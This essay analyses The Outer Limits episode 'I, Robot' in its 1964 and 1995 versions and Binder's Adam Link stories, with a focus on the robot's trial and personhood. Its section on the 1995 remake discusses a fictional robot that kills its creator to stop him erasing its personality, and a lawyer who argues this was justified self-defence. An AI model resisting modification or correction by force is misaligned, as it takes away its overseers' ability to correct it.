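# "I, Robot" on The Outer Limits: the trial of Adam Link in 1964 and 1995

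## The 1939 stories and how they reached television

"I, Robot", the ninth episode of the second season of the American science fiction series *The Outer Limits*, aired on ABC on 14 November 1964. In it, a robot named Adam Link stands trial for murdering Dr. Charles Link, the scientist who built him. The script drew on two magazine stories that Eando Binder published in 1939. When the cable channel Showtime revived the series in 1995, the new producers remade the episode under the same title. Leonard Nimoy acted in both, first as a reporter and then as the robot's lawyer.

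*The Outer Limits* was an anthology series in which each episode told a separate story with its own cast. The only regular was the Control Voice, an unseen narrator who introduced the theme and drew a moral at the end. Before "I, Robot", the Control Voice describes people who build machines to improve on God's world, and warns that "in vain we build the world, unless the builder also grows."

The trial depends on three concepts that are easily confused: legal personhood, moral status and criminal intent. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own property and go to court even though they have no feelings. A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that others can wrong the being itself and not merely damage somebody's property. Criminal intent (*mens rea*) is the guilty state of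 mind that a murder conviction requires in addition to the act. Someone who accidentally knocks a stranger off a roof has killed but not committed murder. A court that tries a robot for murder has to take a position on legal personhood and intent, while the audience's sympathy for the robot has more to do with moral status.

### Binder's two stories

Eando Binder ("E and O") was a pen name for the brothers Earl and Otto Binder. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Binder, Eando*, Earl stopped writing around 1934, and Otto kept the joint byline and wrote the Adam Link series alone. David J. Schow (2011) writes in *In Praise of Bob and Adam* that both brothers worked on the first story, but also that Otto may have written the series by himself.

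"I, Robot" appeared in the January 1939 issue of the pulp magazine *Amazing Stories*. The story is a confession that Adam Link writes while armed men hunt him. It goes back a few weeks to his construction in Dr. Link's basement.

Harris (2018) picks out details of how Binder thought such a machine might work: a brain of "iridium-sponge" cells, a perfect memory, microphones for ears, and eyes like television cameras that see in shades of blue. Dr. Link teaches Adam to walk, talk and behave civilly rather than programming him. After a few weeks he considers Adam's education complete, gives him a name and means him to take a place in human society. Adam wants to serve any human who will have him. In 1939, as Harris points out, "computer" was still a job title for a person, and earlier writers had mostly imagined robots with clockwork for brains. Adam's learning also complicates the question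 of blame, because nobody can excuse or condemn him just by reading out his instructions.

Then a heavy object falls on Dr. Link and kills him. The housekeeper, who has seen just enough of the robot to find him horrifying, assumes he murdered his maker and calls in armed men. They refuse to listen to Adam. When a stray bullet kills Dr. Link's dog, which had stayed loyal to Adam, he begins to fight back. At the house he finds a book that Dr. Link had hidden from him, *Frankenstein*, Mary Shelley's 1818 novel about an artificial creature who turns on his maker. After reading it, he has some idea why people hate him. He decides that a hearing is not worth several human lives, finishes his confession and prepares to switch himself off.

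In every version, Adam finds *Frankenstein* after Dr. Link's death, so the novel could not have given him the idea of killing anyone, though it can help him understand the mob. Robohub's *The original "I, Robot" had a Frankenstein complex* (2022), by the roboticist Robin Murphy, places the discovery after the police have jailed him, a detail missing from other summaries. The 1964 script moved his reading of the novel back into his education, where a prosecutor could use it against him.

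Binder acknowledged his debt to Shelley in the same issue of the magazine, according to The Hooded Utilitarian's *Is Otto Binder and Joe Orlando's "I, Robot" a Protest Novel?* When he collected the stories in a book in 1965, he changed the ending so that Adam no longer reaches for the switch but closes his eyes as the men raise their clubs and guns.

The sequel, "The Trial of Adam Link, Robot", followed in July 1939. In it, Adam gets the hearing he had given up on when a court tries him for the killing of Dr. Link, as it would try a man.

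Retellings differ on the trial's outcome. In one common summary, the court vindicates Adam and frees him. In the fullest account, *The Trial of Robot A-1*, an essay on that year's fictional robot trials, the jury convicts him. The story ends with Adam resigned to deactivation, wondering whether people will remember him as a monster or a man, and he is rescued from death row only at the start of the third story, "Adam Link in Business" (January 1940). In another version, he is found guilty and then pardoned. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, the court nearly condemns Adam, but he wins over his accusers by risking his life to save a little girl from a car.

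Most of this disagreement probably arises because the retellings stop at different points. If Binder convicted Adam in July and reprieved him the following January, someone who read both stories would remember him going free, while someone who read only the July issue would remember him waiting to die. The second story therefore most likely ends with a conviction. The source of the little girl's rescue is harder to determine. The 1964 episode ends with a similar one, so either the scriptwriter took it from Binder or a fan remembered it from television and attributed it to the wrong version.

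Adam survived in print, since Binder wrote eight more stories about him, up to April 1942. In them he builds a companion named Eve, works as a detective, and saves the world from aliens. Most of this is adventure, but the stories keep returning to his standing among humans. According to the summary in *Adam Link in the Comics*, in "Adam Link, Champion Athlete" (July 1940) he competes at sports to show that he deserves to be called a human being, and ends by conceding that robots are not ready for the vote.

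### A robot who explains himself

Most robots in 1930s magazines were meant to frighten people. In *The Complete Robot*, Asimov sorted the robot stories he had read as a teenager into two classes. The larger was Robot-as-Menace, which he came to find unbearable. He put Binder's "saintly robot" in the much smaller class, Robot-as-Pathos, in which cruel humans made lovable machines suffer.

Binder added to the pathos by making the robot the narrator. *Adam Link in the Comics* observes that fictional robots of the time did not usually explain what they were thinking. Adam does so through most of his confession, so the reader knows that Dr. Link's death was an accident while the other characters get it wrong. A trial is a much harder setting for the same facts, because the jury has only the body, the witnesses and whatever the defendant chooses to tell it.

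Adam had predecessors. "The Lost Machine", which John Wyndham published in *Amazing Stories* in April 1932 under the name John Beynon Harris, concerns a stranded Martian robot that *Hugo's Robots* counts as sympathetic. Siglé (2021), in *From monsters to mediators*, describes the story as a first-person narrative about a robot that looks like a coffin with eight legs. Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", in which a man marries an ideal mechanical woman, came out the month before "I, Robot". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction places "I, Robot" in a run of sentimental robot stories from 1938 to 1941 and calls it an "anti-Frankensteinian parable". Two of the later stories in that run already have robots sacrificing themselves for others. Binder's novelty was having a humanlike robot plead his own case in an ordinary American setting, which is a narrower achievement than his reputation suggests.

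In the same month as Adam's trial, *Startling Stories* ran another story about a robot in court, "Robot A-1" by Oscar J. Friend. The state accuses the robot of building a machine that killed seven people in the subway, and he asks to act as his own lawyer. When the prosecutor objects, the robot answers that refusing him would decide whether he is a legal entity before anyone had argued the point, and the judge lets him proceed. His good reply applies to any court in the same position. Friend then drops the problem. The robot dies destroying a giant killing machine, and the wreckage turns out to contain a human brain.

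It is unclear how far Binder meant his story as a protest. He wrote that "The Teacher from Mars", his 1941 story about students who torment a Martian, was a good medium for showing the evils of discrimination, yet he called the moral "incidental". The Hooded Utilitarian doubts that the moral was incidental in either that story or "I, Robot". A commenter on that piece objected that the mob is so plainly evil that no reader would recognise himself in it. The commenter added that Adam is so noble that anyone who is different would seem to need a saint's character to deserve sympathy. The objection also has some force against the television versions, in which Adam's last act is a rescue that destroys him.

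### Binder's title and Asimov's book

The episode adapts Binder's work, though many viewers have assumed that it adapts Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, a 1950 story collection. Asimov recalled in *The Complete Robot* that Binder's story had particularly impressed him, and that on 10 June 1939 he began "Robbie", about a robot nursemaid and a little girl, intending a story of the pathos kind. Partway through, he began to picture robots as industrial products that practical engineers would fit with safety features. That idea led to his Three Laws of Robotics, rules built into every robot, the first of which forbids it to harm a human being. He set them out in full in 1942.

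In a 1979 anthology that reprinted Binder's story, Asimov wrote that his publisher had named his collection *I, Robot* over his objections, eleven years after "Robbie". He added, "My book is now the more famous, but Otto's story was there first." According to Schow, Asimov had wanted to call the book *Mind and Iron*, and the publisher was Martin Greenberg of Gnome Press. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says Asimov took the title as a tribute to Binder, but Asimov's own account is more reliable because the book was his. Schow also calls the first Adam Link story "Adam Link, Robot" and guesses that the television producers chose "I, Robot" because it was punchier, but the simpler explanation is that Binder had already used that title in January 1939.

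The mix-up obscures a difference in how the two writers treat robots. In Asimov's stories, a robot that killed its maker would be an engineering failure, and someone would be sent to find the fault, whereas Binder's robot stands trial. Schow draws a similar contrast, describing Asimov's robot stories as puzzles and Binder's as stories about human rights. Asimov coined the term "Frankenstein complex" for the fear that intelligent robots will rise against their creators, and Robohub traces the idea to the way people treat Adam Link.

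### Robert C. Dennis's script

Joe Orlando drew two comic-book series based on the stories, one for *Weird Science-Fantasy* in 1955 and one for *Creepy* from 1965 to 1967. The 1964 television version came between them. The paperback *Adam Link – Robot* collected the prose stories in 1965.

Robert C. Dennis, who wrote the 1964 episode, had written more than 500 television scripts by the end of his career. Schow counts 21 for *Perry Mason*, the courtroom series about a defence lawyer who clears one accused client after another, and thinks Adam's trial made the episode the same kind of drama. He also finds the premise awkward, asking in what sense Adam is a machine if he has human rights, and why the state would charge him with murder, a human crime, if he has none. In his view the episode's melodrama obscures these questions, though he found it reasonably engrossing.

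Binder wrote the story as a confession in which the robot narrates his own innocence. This was a problem for Dennis because it left little for a court to decide. He told the story through testimony and flashbacks instead, so he needed human characters to speak for Adam and about him. He invented Thurman Cutler, a retired attorney who has to be coaxed into taking the case. He turned a nameless newspaperman, whom Binder mentions only in passing, into the reporter Judson Ellis. He also changed Dr. Link's male relative into a niece, Nina, who is Adam's only friend in the courtroom.

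Leon Benson directed the episode. Howard Da Silva played Cutler, and Schow calls him a joy to watch, though he is unenthusiastic about much of the episode. Schow compares the character to the lawyers of *Inherit the Wind*, the drama based on the 1925 trial of a Tennessee teacher for teaching evolution. Nimoy played Ellis, two years before *Star Trek*. Marianna Hill played Nina, Ford Rainey the prosecutor Thomas Coyle, and Peter Brocco Dr. Link. Read Morgan wore Adam's metal suit and John Caper Jr. provided his voice, both uncredited. By Schow's count, the original series had only one other robot, which looked human.

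Seeleg Lester, the story editor, remembered fighting ABC that season over scripts without a threatening monster. When he described this one, a network executive named Adrian Samish asked, "Who the hell cares about a pile of tin?" Samish's objection was commercial, but it raised the question of moral status. If nothing that happens to Adam matters for Adam's sake, an audience has no reason to watch him stand trial. Lester's answer was that he got a lump in his throat when he watched the broadcast and saw that pile of tin throw himself in front of a truck to save a little girl.

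## The 1964 trial, step by step

The episode opens with Adam on the run for the murder of Dr. Link. A mob led by lawmen is chasing him when he sees a little girl, Evie, drowning in a river. He stops to pull her out and breaks her arm. The Avocado's *The Outer Limits*, a review of the episode, notes that Evie is terrified of him and that his pursuers assume the worst of everything he does. They surround him in a remote shack and take him into custody.

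The police mean to dismantle Adam at once, but Nina Link insists on a trial. Her stand attracts Judson Ellis, who sees a good tabloid story in a robot accused of murder and gives her the money to bring Thurman Cutler out of retirement. According to the blog post *Episode Spotlight* (2014) on My Life in the Glow of The Outer Limits, Cutler takes the case grudgingly and then bullies the district attorney, Thomas Coyle, into "a trial of sorts". A judge sitting without a jury will decide whether Adam is guilty and, if he is, how to dispose of him. A guilty verdict would probably mean dismantling, as the police had planned.

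In a 2007 forum post, *Twilight Zone or Outer Limits, the mind boggles*, a viewer called cinemalover recalls Coyle trying to convince a jury that robots by their nature cannot be trusted. The post wrongly credits the story to Asimov, so the blog is the safer source.

While Adam waits for the trial, he bends the bars of his cell to show Cutler that he could leave whenever he liked, but he stays and describes his grief at Dr. Link's death. Cutler could take this as proof that his client respects the court, though Coyle, who isn't there, could have pointed out that the town had no cell strong enough to hold Adam.

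### Evidence that Adam killed Dr. Link

Adam is charged with wilfully murdering his creator. The main witness is Fred, a local man who found Adam with the body. According to the most detailed account, a user review on IMDb, a heavy shelf fell on Dr. Link, and Adam was lifting it when Fred came in and concluded that the robot had hit the old man with it. The reviewer wrongly credits the Binder brothers with the teleplay, so these details may be unreliable. But My Life in the Glow of The Outer Limits also describes Adam standing over Dr. Link in confusion and asking Fred for help.

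Fred saw a robot, a shelf and a man on the floor, but not the blow. He would have seen the same thing whether Adam had killed Dr. Link or was trying to rescue him. Examining the shelf and its fixings would have tested the two accounts better than anything Fred could add.

The case against Adam also includes an argument by elimination. Natalie Devitt quotes it in the television column she writes with Holmes for Galactic Journey, a website that reviews old science fiction as if it had just come out: "Doc was alone in his lab. Nobody else could have done it." The argument assumes that somebody did it. If the shelf simply fell, the fact that nobody but Adam was in the laboratory with Doc proves nothing.

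Devitt adds that someone saw Adam and Dr. Link arguing shortly before the death. This is weak evidence of a motive, since people who live and work together often argue, but it suggests that Adam had his own opinions and would defend them against his maker.

The most damaging evidence on this side of the case is that Adam read everything in Dr. Link's library, including *Frankenstein*. *The Outer Limits (original TV episodes part 5)*, an episode guide on the site HorrorNews, says that the defence never fully recovers from this. Coyle infers that the novel gave Adam the idea of killing his creator.

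This is a poor inference, because Adam's reading shows at most that he knew what murder was. He had read the whole library, and Coyle picked out the one book that suited the charge. Shelley's creature also never kills Victor Frankenstein. He murders people Frankenstein loves, and when Frankenstein dies of illness on a ship in the Arctic, the creature mourns over the body. The novel has a murder trial too, in which a court condemns an innocent servant, Justine Moritz, for a death the creature caused.

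My Life in the Glow of The Outer Limits complains that Adam, who had read so much, presumably including medical textbooks, should have recognised a dead man at once instead of standing there and asking for help. The blogger means this as a criticism of the script, but Coyle could have raised it in cross-examination to challenge Adam's story. The best answer is probably that Adam had read about death but had never seen it.

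Coyle also has a theory of how the killing happened, known only from the IMDb review. He suggests that Dr. Link unconsciously passed on some of his own personality to Adam, including his flaws. Dr. Link was supposedly claustrophobic, and in this account Adam panicked when Dr. Link tried to pack him up for shipment to another site, flailed about and struck him dead. The theory would explain how a gentle robot came to kill, but it needs evidence that Dr. Link had the phobia and that a builder can transfer one to a machine. Even then, it would only show that the killing could have happened this way.

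It also fits badly with the evidence about the book, because a robot who copies a murder from a novel has planned it, not lashed out without thinking in a packing crate. Coyle needs the planned killing for a charge of wilful murder, but the outburst in the crate is more believable.

The court has Adam's word to weigh against all this. He insists throughout that the death was an accident, and the audience knows he is telling the truth. The IMDb reviewer, who first saw the episode at 15, remembers him saying so in a mechanical monotone, which would not have helped him with a judge looking for signs of sincerity.

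### Evidence that Adam is dangerous

Coyle has a much stronger case that Adam is powerful enough to hurt people without meaning to, which Evie's broken arm proves regardless of what happened in the laboratory.

The defence's own evidence supports the same conclusion. Flashbacks show Adam crawling on the floor, reading the primer *See Tommy Run* and learning by trial and error as a child does. *The Outer Limits (original TV episodes part 5)* takes this testimony to mean that his apparently violent acts came from not knowing his own strength, or from not grasping some of the vaguer human ideas and emotions. That is a good defence against an accusation of malice, but it doesn't show that Adam is safe, because unlike a small child he is strong enough to seriously injure an adult.

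In a flashback, the housekeeper, Mrs. MacRae, screams and faints when Adam first moves. He looks frightening but has done nothing yet, so her reaction is evidence about her and the town, though a judge could easily count it against him.

Then Coyle arranges a demonstration. After someone tampers with his circuits, Adam goes berserk in the courtroom, smashes the furniture and almost kills the judge. According to *My Life in the Glow of The Outer Limits*, this decides the case against him.

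The demonstration shows that Adam is immensely strong and that a person with access to his wiring can make him violent. That is a fair argument for restricting access to the wiring, and perhaps for keeping Adam away from people. But it doesn't show how he behaves when nobody has interfered with him, and in Coyle's own theory Dr. Link was packing the robot, not rewiring him. A prosecutor who drugged a human prisoner until he attacked someone could not fairly offer the attack as proof of an earlier murder.

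The confusion was worse because one judge had to decide both whether Adam was guilty and what to do with him, and evidence that mattered to the second question could easily affect his answer to the first. By the end, he was also deciding the fate of a defendant who had nearly killed him.

### The verdict and the truck

The judge finds Adam guilty and orders his destruction. According to TV Tropes, the court instead rules that Adam is just a machine and sentences him to dismantling. Schow, the blog and the IMDb review all report a guilty verdict, so TV Tropes is probably describing the sentence, which treats Adam as equipment even though the verdict treats him as a murderer.

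As guards lead Adam out of the courthouse in shackles, a child wanders into the path of a truck. According to the blog, she is Evie, whose arm is still broken. Adam snaps the shackles and gets her out of the way, but the truck smashes him to pieces. The IMDb reviewer remembers the vehicle as the prison wagon that had come to collect him. Cutler speaks the last line of any character: "That terrible monster won't ever harm anybody again."

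The script keeps the conviction that probably ends Binder's second story, but rules out any later reprieve. It also changes what Adam's death means. In Binder's first story, he plans to switch himself off without a hearing. On television, he dies after a court has convicted him, while doing something the court thought he was unlikely to do.

During the courtroom demonstration, Adam used his strength on the people around him after somebody had altered his circuits. In the street he uses the same strength to save a child from a truck, without anyone having tampered with him. The rescue does not prove that he was innocent of Dr. Link's death, since a murderer might also save a child, but it is much better evidence than Coyle's of how Adam behaves when left alone.

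The idea was not new in 1964. cinemalover points out that in Asimov's "Robbie", published in 1940, a robot saves a little girl from an oncoming vehicle in almost the same way, which makes Asimov a possible source for the scene. Joseph Mallozzi, who blogged about the whole series in 2025, thought the ending would have worked far better if *The Twilight Zone* had not used the idea two years earlier in "I Sing the Body Electric", about a robot grandmother.

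The Control Voice then returns to the episode's opening warning that people build in vain unless they also grow. In the closing narration, as transcribed in Fandom's *I, Robot*, he says that every disaster brings a little progress, and that people will build more robots and learn to make them better. He ends with the hope that man, "given enough time", "may learn how to do the same for himself." The talk of better robots is odd after this story, because Adam had little wrong with him apart from the clumsiness that broke Evie's arm. The final clause fits the story better, since the audience has just watched the people in the courtroom fail.

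### Borrowings from *Frankenstein*

Adam's reading is one of the episode's many references to *Frankenstein*, which draw on two different versions of the story. In James Whale's 1931 film, the monster accidentally drowns a little girl he meets beside a lake. In Shelley's novel, the creature pulls a drowning girl from a river, and her companion shoots him for it. The episode's opening looks like the film but follows the novel's plot. *My Life in the Glow of The Outer Limits* calls the scene nearly a shot-for-shot remake of Whale's, except that Adam saves the child.

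Some of the audience may have missed the visual joke. The same blog reports that the drowning was missing from prints of the film from 1937 until 1986, so in 1964 only viewers who remembered it from before 1937 could have compared the two scenes.

The Avocado sees a second scene from Whale's *Frankenstein* restaged in the capture, where the mob closes in on Adam's shack as the villagers close in on the windmill. It also likens the shack to the blind man's hut, which comes from the 1935 sequel, *Bride of Frankenstein*. The reviewer argues that all these parallels create tension between how Adam looks and what he is, because viewers recognise a monster movie but then see the monster behave well.

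The dialogue is less subtle. Ellis's first line describes the case as Frankenstein killed by his own creation or, in Devitt's version, by "his own monster". Cutler's bitter remark over the wreckage also uses the word "monster".

The two sides in court could almost be arguing from different versions of *Frankenstein*. In Whale's film, the monster hardly speaks and has a criminal's brain, which an assistant stole by mistake. Shelley's creature is articulate, educates himself from books and turns violent after people reject him. Coyle's theory of an inherited phobia resembles the film's explanation, since both attribute the killing to a defect in how the killer was made. Although Coyle holds up Shelley's book as the source of the crime, his picture of Adam comes mostly from the film. The flashbacks to Adam's schooling are closer to the novel.

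### What critics made of it

Almost everyone who writes about the episode thinks it overdoes *Frankenstein*. The blogger at My Life in the Glow of The Outer Limits argues that this hurts the trial, because by the time the court learns what Adam has read, the audience has heard and seen the comparison so often that the revelation has little force. Devitt, who is fond of references to Shelley, still suspects the episode has too many.

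The other common complaint is that the episode is dull to look at. The same blogger calls it limp and amateurish, and blames Leon Benson, who never directed another *Outer Limits*, for giving the cameraman nothing interesting to film. The blogger also dislikes the owlish robot suit and finds the distorted electronic voice hard to follow. Devitt also wanted more creative photography, but enjoyed the flashbacks and gave the episode three stars. cinemalover called it stagebound and a wasted opportunity and gave it 4 out of 10, but admitted to an Asimov fan's bias.

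Schow finds the episode restrained but "top-heavy with phony, ill-timed 'climaxes'", and thinks the melodrama obscures the moral questions. The courtroom rampage, the most exciting scene in the trial, is the obvious example. It lets the judge decide the case on the basis of fear, so the court never has to determine what kind of thing Adam is. Mallozzi liked Adam and the set-up but thought the move into court slowed the story.

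The episode's defenders tend to like the courtroom best. The strongest defense comes from a reader named Gary, commenting on Schow's essay. He believes that, apart from the 1962 film *The Creation of the Humanoids*, this was the first filmed drama to use a nonhuman as a metaphor for a minority denied its rights. In his reading, the court convicts Adam for "the color of his metallic skin, so to speak" and not for anything he did. He rejects the complaint that the public trial is too much like *Perry Mason*. He thinks the ordinary setting strengthens the story because it shows respectable American institutions condemning someone innocent while following their usual procedures. He also defends the robot's mask, whose simplified, apelike face he thinks can look either sympathetic or menacing.

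Other admirers agree with parts of this. The Avocado counts the episode among the saddest of the series and says it holds up a mirror to society. A second reviewer on IMDb gave it 8 out of 10, finding it preachy and far too obvious about *Frankenstein* but praising it for giving both sides real arguments and making Adam's opponents more than stock villains. In *The Outer Limits*, a review of the DVD set, Chaw (2004) gave the episode three and a half stars out of four and called it tight and entertaining, with a lasting message.

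Chaw also sees a resemblance to *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which an Alabama jury convicts a black man, Tom Robinson, of a rape he did not commit. The comparison partly supports Gary's reading. Both courts convict on a story the evidence does not support, and the town thinks both defendants look guilty before anyone has testified. But Robinson is not dangerous, so the fear of him is pure prejudice, whereas Adam can bend iron bars and has just wrecked a courtroom. People have some reason to fear Adam, but the judge wrongly treats that reason as proof that he murdered Dr. Link.

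## The 1995 remake: may a machine be tried?

Spelling (1995) reports in *Leonard Nimoy Returns to 'The Outer Limits'* that Leonard Nimoy and his son Adam proposed remaking "I, Robot" while discussing the revival of the series, in which Leonard had once appeared. Showtime aired the remake on 23 July 1995. The producers generally wanted new stories, and this was the only remake among the first 43 episodes, though the series later remade a few other 1960s scripts.

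Adam Nimoy directed the remake. According to Front Row Features' *Adam Nimoy Celebrates His Dad in 'For the Love of Spock' Doc*, he had been an entertainment lawyer before moving into television, and his father, Leonard Nimoy, thought the legal training helped with this episode. Leonard chose to play the lawyer, Thurman Cutler, instead of the reporter, and avoided rewatching the original.

Alison Lea Bingeman wrote the script. She dropped the reporter and turned Dr. Link's niece Nina into a daughter, Mina, played by Cyndy Preston. Jake McKinnon wore the robot suit and John Novak supplied the voice. Schow points out that Robert C. Dennis received no credit, although the script reused two of his characters.

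### A killing the audience sees

Binder and Dennis both made Dr. Link's death an accident. In the remake, Dr. Link is working on Adam's central memory one evening when the robot suddenly activates and kills him. A lab assistant finds Adam wrecking the laboratory, and Adam escapes by crashing through a window. When a policeman finds him in a back alley, Adam asks the officer to contact Dr. Link, apparently unaware that he is dead.

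Adam goes quietly to a cell. According to Apple TV's synopsis, the most detailed account of the plot, he can play back his memories for other people. He does so for Mina and Detective Barclay but finds no record of his outburst, which the audience knows about before he does.

### Why the defence wants a murder charge

The police prepare to take Adam apart, and everyone expects a hearing the following Monday to approve it. TV Tropes calls this a capacity hearing, where the judge will decide whether Adam can stand trial. If he can, he will face a murder charge; otherwise he is faulty equipment and the authorities can scrap him.

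Mina hires Cutler, a retired civil rights lawyer, who decides that Adam's best hope is a murder charge. According to IMDb's plot summary, he reasons that a court cannot try Adam for murder without first recognising his humanity. So at the hearing, Cutler tries to get his own client prosecuted, while the prosecutor, Carrie Emerson, asks the judge to dismiss the case.

In an ordinary American court, a lawyer who questions a client's fitness for trial is usually trying to prevent the trial, and a defendant found unfit usually goes to a hospital. Adam is certain to be scrapped without a trial, so Cutler's advice to seek one is sound, even though Adam might be convicted of murder. Cutler also has a selfish reason for wanting a trial, because the publicity would make him famous again.

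Schow had complained that the 1964 episode obscured the question of how a state could charge a machine with murder. In the remake, Bingeman made that question the entire subject of the court case.

### The argument at the hearing

Emerson argues that Adam is a machine and that people who know him have mistaken its workings for a mind. She makes the point best when she questions Mina, who testifies that she regards Adam as a brother. Emerson asks how Mina knows that he was really reading the material she gave him. Mina says that he looked at it and remembered it. Emerson replies that a photocopier scans documents and a laptop stores them. Mina answers, "Laptop computers don't enjoy poetry," and says that Adam liked the sound of it, especially when she read it to him. Emerson then asks whether he was merely reacting as she wanted him to because he was programmed to.

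Emerson's argument is stronger than Mina's. Anyone would expect a computer to have a good memory. The poetry is more interesting, but Dr. Link could have built a robot that acted pleased when his daughter read aloud, and Mina would have seen the same thing. To answer Emerson, she needs an example of Adam going against what his programmers wanted, but the one that eventually emerges at the hearing is the killing.

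Cutler admits that Adam is not human but argues that Adam's intelligence and will are enough to earn him a trial. In his view, it is an accident of birth that Adam is not flesh and blood, and "the Constitution is purposely blind to such accidents." Nimoy was fond of that line and quoted it to Spelling.

The argument is good advocacy, but its history is poor. The Constitution of 1787 counted an enslaved person as three-fifths of a free one when it shared out seats in Congress, and the country had to amend it after the Civil War to make it blinder. Judge Clancy's remark that the Constitution is a constantly changing document suits Cutler's case better. A contributor to IMDb lists the remark as an error because only 27 of 33 proposed amendments passed, but courts have also changed their reading of the same words many times.

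Cutler's line also answers only the objection that Adam isn't flesh and blood. A photocopier isn't flesh and blood either, so Cutler still has to show that Adam has the intelligence and will he claims for him.

Besides making arguments, the other side relies on a security guard who lies under oath to make Adam seem dangerous. The lie is hardly necessary, since Adam has killed a man. It also has little to do with whether the judge should let Adam be tried, because dangerous people stand trial every day.

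Then an experiment on Adam's hardware sends him berserk in the courtroom. Schow lists this scene, along with the bending of the cell bars, among those the remake copied from 1964. The rampage ruined Adam's chances in the original, but in the remake it makes him remember killing Dr. Link.

This memory would be disastrous for most defendants, but it may help at a capacity hearing, because a defendant who can remember the act and describe his state of mind is easier to put on trial than one who can't. Emerson could fairly have asked whether to trust a memory that surfaced while somebody was interfering with the circuits, though the audience has already seen the killing.

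### What Dr. Link was doing to Adam

A mention of Adam's funding makes Cutler suspicious. He and Mina discover that, after losing his earlier funding, Dr. Link had gone to a defence contractor that wanted an army of robot soldiers, with Adam as the prototype. Colonel Birch, an officer who has been watching the hearing closely, tells Cutler that Dr. Link was trying to erase Adam's gentle side because it was interfering with the conversion. Birch threatens to ruin Cutler if he continues, because a murder trial would put the project in the newspapers. A ruling that Adam is equipment would suit Birch because it would avoid a public trial.

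In Schow's account of the erasure, Dr. Link was "lobotomizing" Adam so that the military contractors could *not* use him. Schow is probably mistaken, since io9's *Leonard Nimoy Is Asking For A Robo-Strangling*, TV Tropes and Apple TV all say the purpose was to make Adam able to kill. Schow's version would make Dr. Link a protector who went too far, whereas Cutler uses financial accounts and company memos to argue that the need for money forced Dr. Link into the erasure. "Forced" may be too strong, because according to io9 he stood to lose his funding, which is strong pressure but far from compulsion.

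Cutler argues that Adam killed in self-defence, because the erasure threatened him with something like death and he reacted as any human might. Strictly, this argument belongs in the murder trial, since it is a reason to acquit him. But it also helps at the hearing, because a robot who fights to keep his personality seems to have one. Adam had also been rejecting the military programming, so he was not simply doing what his programmers wanted.

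Emerson could reply that faulty machines also fail to do what their programmers want. TV Tropes describes the event that set Adam off as a malfunction. Adam's testimony does not settle the matter. He plays the memory of the killing for the court and says that he was in a dreamlike state, which sounds less like a decision than Cutler would want. The evidence fits both a frightened person lashing out and a machine that went wrong while someone was working on it. Mina's stories about the poetry probably support the first reading better than the killing does, because they show what Adam was like on an ordinary day.

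### The ruling and the rescue

While they wait for the decision, Mina is so frightened that she wants Adam to run away with her. He refuses because he wants people to accept him as human, and he thinks they will only if he faces his fate with dignity. He has worn heavy restraints throughout the hearing, though he is strong enough to break them.

The judge rules that Adam is a person and will stand trial for murder. Schow instead remembers the court pronouncing Adam innocent and sending him into state custody. The two reports may describe the same scene, since a defendant who has just won the right to a trial would normally go back into custody. "Innocent" is probably a slip, because a judge at a capacity hearing does not decide guilt.

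Adam dies before the trial. As he leaves the courthouse, he breaks free to push someone out of the path of a vehicle and is run over. Sources disagree about whom he saves. TV Tropes and TMDB name Emerson, and Schow also says it was the prosecutor. Apple TV's synopsis says it was Birch, whom the crowd knocks into the road in front of a speeding police van. The evidence favours Emerson. She also makes the better ending, because Adam gives his life for the woman who compared him to a photocopier, rather than for a man who had helped to turn him into a weapon.

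TV Tropes points out that repeating the 1964 ending is awkward after reversing the ruling, since Adam dies proving his humanity "even though he just proved it!" In 1964 the rescue contradicted the court's ruling, but in 1995 the court has already agreed with him, and his death mainly prevents the murder trial that he and Cutler fought for. Neither a jury nor Bingeman has to decide whether he was justified in killing Dr. Link.

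When the judge rules that Adam can stand trial, he finds only that Adam is the kind of being who can be guilty, which is true of even the worst murderers. By rescuing Emerson, Adam shows that he is also good, and that he will take a risk for someone who has given him no reason to.

The Control Voice opens the remake by recalling that man, made in God's image, fell from grace, and wonders whether man's own creations will fall too. At the end he answers: "Empathy, sacrifice, love. These qualities are not confined to walls of flesh and blood". He places them in the best parts of man's soul, wherever that soul lives. This narration is much more flattering to people than the 1964 one because it credits Adam's goodness to the human soul. The praise is odd, since humans in the story tried to erase that goodness and sell what was left to the military.

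The test set by the narrator, the Control Voice, also differs from Cutler's. Under Cutler's argument, a cold, selfish robot with a mind and will of its own would have the same claim to a trial as Adam, but it would fail the Control Voice's test. The ending makes the two tests easy to confuse because Adam passes both.

### Is it a better story if he did it?

Schow objects mainly that the killing discards the original's best idea, that people take Adam for a murderer because he looks like a monster. The audience watches Adam kill Dr. Link, so the accusation is no longer wrong, and people have a much better reason to fear him than his appearance. Schow concedes that the twist is somewhat interesting but thinks it ruins the theme.

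He is right that the remake loses nearly all of the story about prejudice. The only trace of it is the guard who lies to make Adam look worse.

io9 praises the same twist as the thing that makes the episode "truly great", because the robot in this kind of story usually turns out to be innocent and the whole case a misunderstanding. There is a good argument on that side. An innocent robot is easy to defend, and a viewer can take Adam's part in 1964 without forming any opinion about what a court should do with a robot who kills. In 1995 the viewer has to say either that Adam was entitled to fight back or that he deserves a fair trial even if he wasn't.

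The remake is the harder story for most of its length, but Bingeman softens it. Adam does not remember the killing at first, and the military is responsible for erasing the memory. Mina forgives him for her father's death so readily that TV Tropes lists it under "Easily Forgiven". A daughter who loved both her father and Adam, and could not decide what Adam deserved, would have tested the audience more.

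One contributor to the forum thread *1990s Best episodes* thought the military funding and the erasure were unnecessary, because the falling shelf had been enough in the 1964 version, but otherwise found the episode "very satisfying". In 2019, an IMDb user ranked it among the best of the first season and called the ending a cliché that still works.

Opinions differ most on Nimoy. Schow thinks he plays the lawyer listlessly, after bringing so much energy to the reporter in 1964, and finds Preston's Mina grating. io9's reviewer loves the lawyer's "weirdly brilliant maneuvers" and his rudeness to his client, including a scene where he calls the client a mannequin and is nearly strangled. The reviewer suspects Nimoy is better in the role than Howard Da Silva, but admits to not having seen the original. The forum contributor enjoyed hearing the actor who played Spock, the *Star Trek* character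 famous for suppressing his feelings, lecture a court on the importance of emotion.

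## Can a machine be guilty? Testing the two cases

Schow asked why a state would charge a machine with murder, a human crime. Courts already convict defendants that are not human, so the charge is less strange than it looks. As Chesterman (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, a company can commit a crime and pay a fine, although it usually has fewer rights than a human being.

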